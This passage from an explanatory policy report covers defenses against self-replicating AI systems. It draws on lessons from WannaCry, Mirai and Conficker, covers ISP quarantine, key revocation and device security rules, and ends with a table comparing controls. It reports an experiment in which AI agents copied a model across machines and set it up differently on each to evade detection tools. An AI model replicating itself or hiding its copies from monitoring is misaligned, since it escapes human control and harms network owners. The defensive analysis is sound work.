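A reporting deadline can start only after a developer learns of an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, so a duty to search test records regularly might save more time than a shorter deadline. Reports help only if the recipient can act on them, for example by warning internet providers and hosting companies the same day.

Congress may add federal rules. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

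Large developers can afford security teams and auditors, and a single national rule would save them from following several state laws. Small developers would find the same duties harder to meet, which is why California applies its heaviest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that sell audits and safety tests would gain customers from almost any version of these laws.

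### Protecting devices and removing infections

When copies are already spreading, defenders can make devices harder to enter, cut off the accounts that copies use and clean infected machines. These measures reduce copying or shorten the time each copy runs, so they can work without reaching every device. They are the main defense against a small replicator that carries its own weights, and they would be useful against ordinary malware even if no such replicator appeared.

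#### What earlier outbreaks teach

In May 2017, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak by luck when he registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. Copies that could reach the address stopped spreading. But the machines remained vulnerable until someone updated them, and in August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

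Mirai, the botnet that hijacked routers and cameras in 2016, was easy to remove from a single device. It existed only in temporary memory, so restarting the device deleted it. A device that still had its factory password could be reinfected. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the code, and other criminals kept making new versions. Arresting the people who launch a replicator would not by itself stop others who have the code from doing the same.

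Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, shows that cutting off a worm's operators does not necessarily remove the worm. Its copies contacted a changing list of web addresses for orders. Security companies and internet authorities jointly registered or blocked those addresses, even after a new version raised the number from 250 a day to 50,000. This kept the operators from using most of the botnet, and they eventually abandoned it. But six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, and researchers at Delft University of Technology found that national clean-up centers had made no visible difference.

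That partial success depended on Conficker needing instructions from its operators. In August 2023 the FBI also used a botnet's own control system to remove it. The FBI took over the servers behind the Qakbot botnet and sent an uninstaller to infected computers, after identifying more than 700,000 of them. A replicator that makes its own decisions might have no address to block and no channel for sending an uninstaller.

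Internet providers may be able to do better. In a 2019 study of Mirai infections at one provider, researchers from Delft and elsewhere found that quarantining infected customers' connections until they dealt with the problem cleared 92 percent of infections within 14 days. When customers weren't notified, 58 to 74 percent of infections disappeared anyway, and sending only an email made no measurable difference. Only 5 percent of affected customers had another infection in the next five months.

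If infections disappear at a constant rate, clearing 92 percent in 14 days means they last about 5.5 days on average, compared with 10 to 16 days for customers who received no notice. A replicator that makes one copy every three days would then have a reproduction number of about 1.8. Quarantine alone wouldn't stop it, but with quarantine in place, defenders would have to prevent only about 46 percent of its copying. The real result could be worse, since a replicator saved to permanent storage would survive the restart that removes Mirai.

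#### What changes when malware adapts

The update that protected computers against WannaCry would not be enough against a worm that can look for other weaknesses, like the Toronto worm. Suppose a company fixes any given flaw on 90 percent of its machines. A worm that uses one flaw can enter the other 10 percent. A worm that can use any of five flaws can enter 41 percent, if missing one fix makes a machine no more or less likely to miss another. The fixes would lower a reproduction number of 3.3 to 0.3 for the one-flaw worm, but only to about 1.4 for the five-flaw worm, so its outbreak could still grow.

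Measures that work regardless of which flaw an attack exploits therefore become more valuable. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* quotes security managers who recommend removing default passwords, dividing networks into separate parts, giving each program only the access it needs and watching for unusual use of graphics processors. They also suggest temporary protection against new flaws within hours and full repairs within days. One of them, Trevor Horwitz, says AI threats don't make these controls obsolete, but do make it more expensive to carry them out poorly.

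Adaptation also makes copies harder to recognize. In Palisade's experiment, agents transferred the model by several methods and set it up differently on each machine, so a security tool that looked for one file name or one method would miss many copies. Large transfers and heavy processor use were more consistent signs. Companies can monitor their machines for these signs, but hardly anyone does so for devices like television boxes.

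Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that people may need to release defensive AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Such agents could respond as fast as an adaptive worm. But Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install the missing update, produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. A defensive agent that enters machines without permission would also break the same laws as the attacker, so it would be safer for internet providers and manufacturers to run such agents only on systems they are responsible for.

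#### Closing accounts and securing new devices

Revoking stolen keys is the strongest control on API-based replicators. If a copy needs four days to find another usable account, closing each stolen account within three days will make the population shrink. This requires every provider the replicator can use to respond quickly, and customers may lose service if a provider closes the wrong account. Revoking keys doesn't work on a replicator that has its own weights.

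Some governments have begun to regulate the devices themselves. Since April 2024, the UK has banned the sale of connected consumer products with a shared default password. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates, usually for at least five years. These rules slightly raise the price of a device and can prevent many kinds of attack.

Device security rules will take years to have their full effect, because they mostly cover new products. If owners replace 15 percent of the remaining vulnerable devices each year and every replacement is secure, it would take more than seven years to cut the number of vulnerable devices by 70 percent. That cut is needed to stop a replicator with a reproduction number of 3.3, assuming its copying falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable devices. Sellers of unofficial television boxes may also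 ignore the rules, so customs officers and online marketplaces would have to keep those boxes off the market. Recalls or provider quarantines could work faster, but someone would have to compensate owners or deal with their complaints.

The makers of the cheapest boxes save money by leaving out security, and the attacks harm people who aren't their customers. Proxy services that sell hijacked connections also benefit from weak devices. Security companies, meanwhile, have a reason to exaggerate new threats, but Mike Wilkes, who works for one, told TechTarget that companies shouldn't waste money on products advertised as anti-AI malware. Four days before it published its warning about AI worms, Anthropic announced a program to help protect critical infrastructure with its Claude models. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told ETV Bharat that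 the warning matched similar recent findings, though nobody had independently verified it. Criminals already exploit default passwords, so the case for removing them doesn't depend on whether the warning is right.

### Which controls reach which routes

Only chip controls do much to slow a competent developer that wants to build its own version. Limits on release and better weight security can both prevent copying, but weight security can't protect a model whose developer publishes the weights. If a self-replicating system uses a provider's model, the provider can close its accounts. If it runs on its own copy of the weights, defenders have to remove it from each machine or keep it from entering new ones.

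| Control | Adoption by customers | Independent rebuilding | Copying of weights | Replicator with its own weights | Replicator using a company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-replication | Keeps it out of lawful products | Deters lawful developers | No direct effect | Prevents some accidents; weak against criminals | Prevents some accidents; weak against criminals |
| Company thresholds | Can delay the company's own products | None | Can lead to better security | None if the weights are already public | Can lead to closer monitoring |
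| Limits on open-weight release | Little effect on hosted products | Slows developers who build on open weights | Strong before release, none afterwards | Strong before release, none afterwards | Little |
| Chip controls and identity checks | Little | Causes a delay of months or years | Limits who can run a large model | Some effect on rented servers, none on household devices | Little |
| Containment, weight security and reporting | Makes accidents less likely | None | Strong against theft, none against deliberate release | Can prevent an accidental launch and speed up the response | Can prevent an accidental launch and speed up the response |
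| Device security, revoked keys and takedowns | Little | None | None | Slows growth and can reverse it | Strong if providers act quickly |
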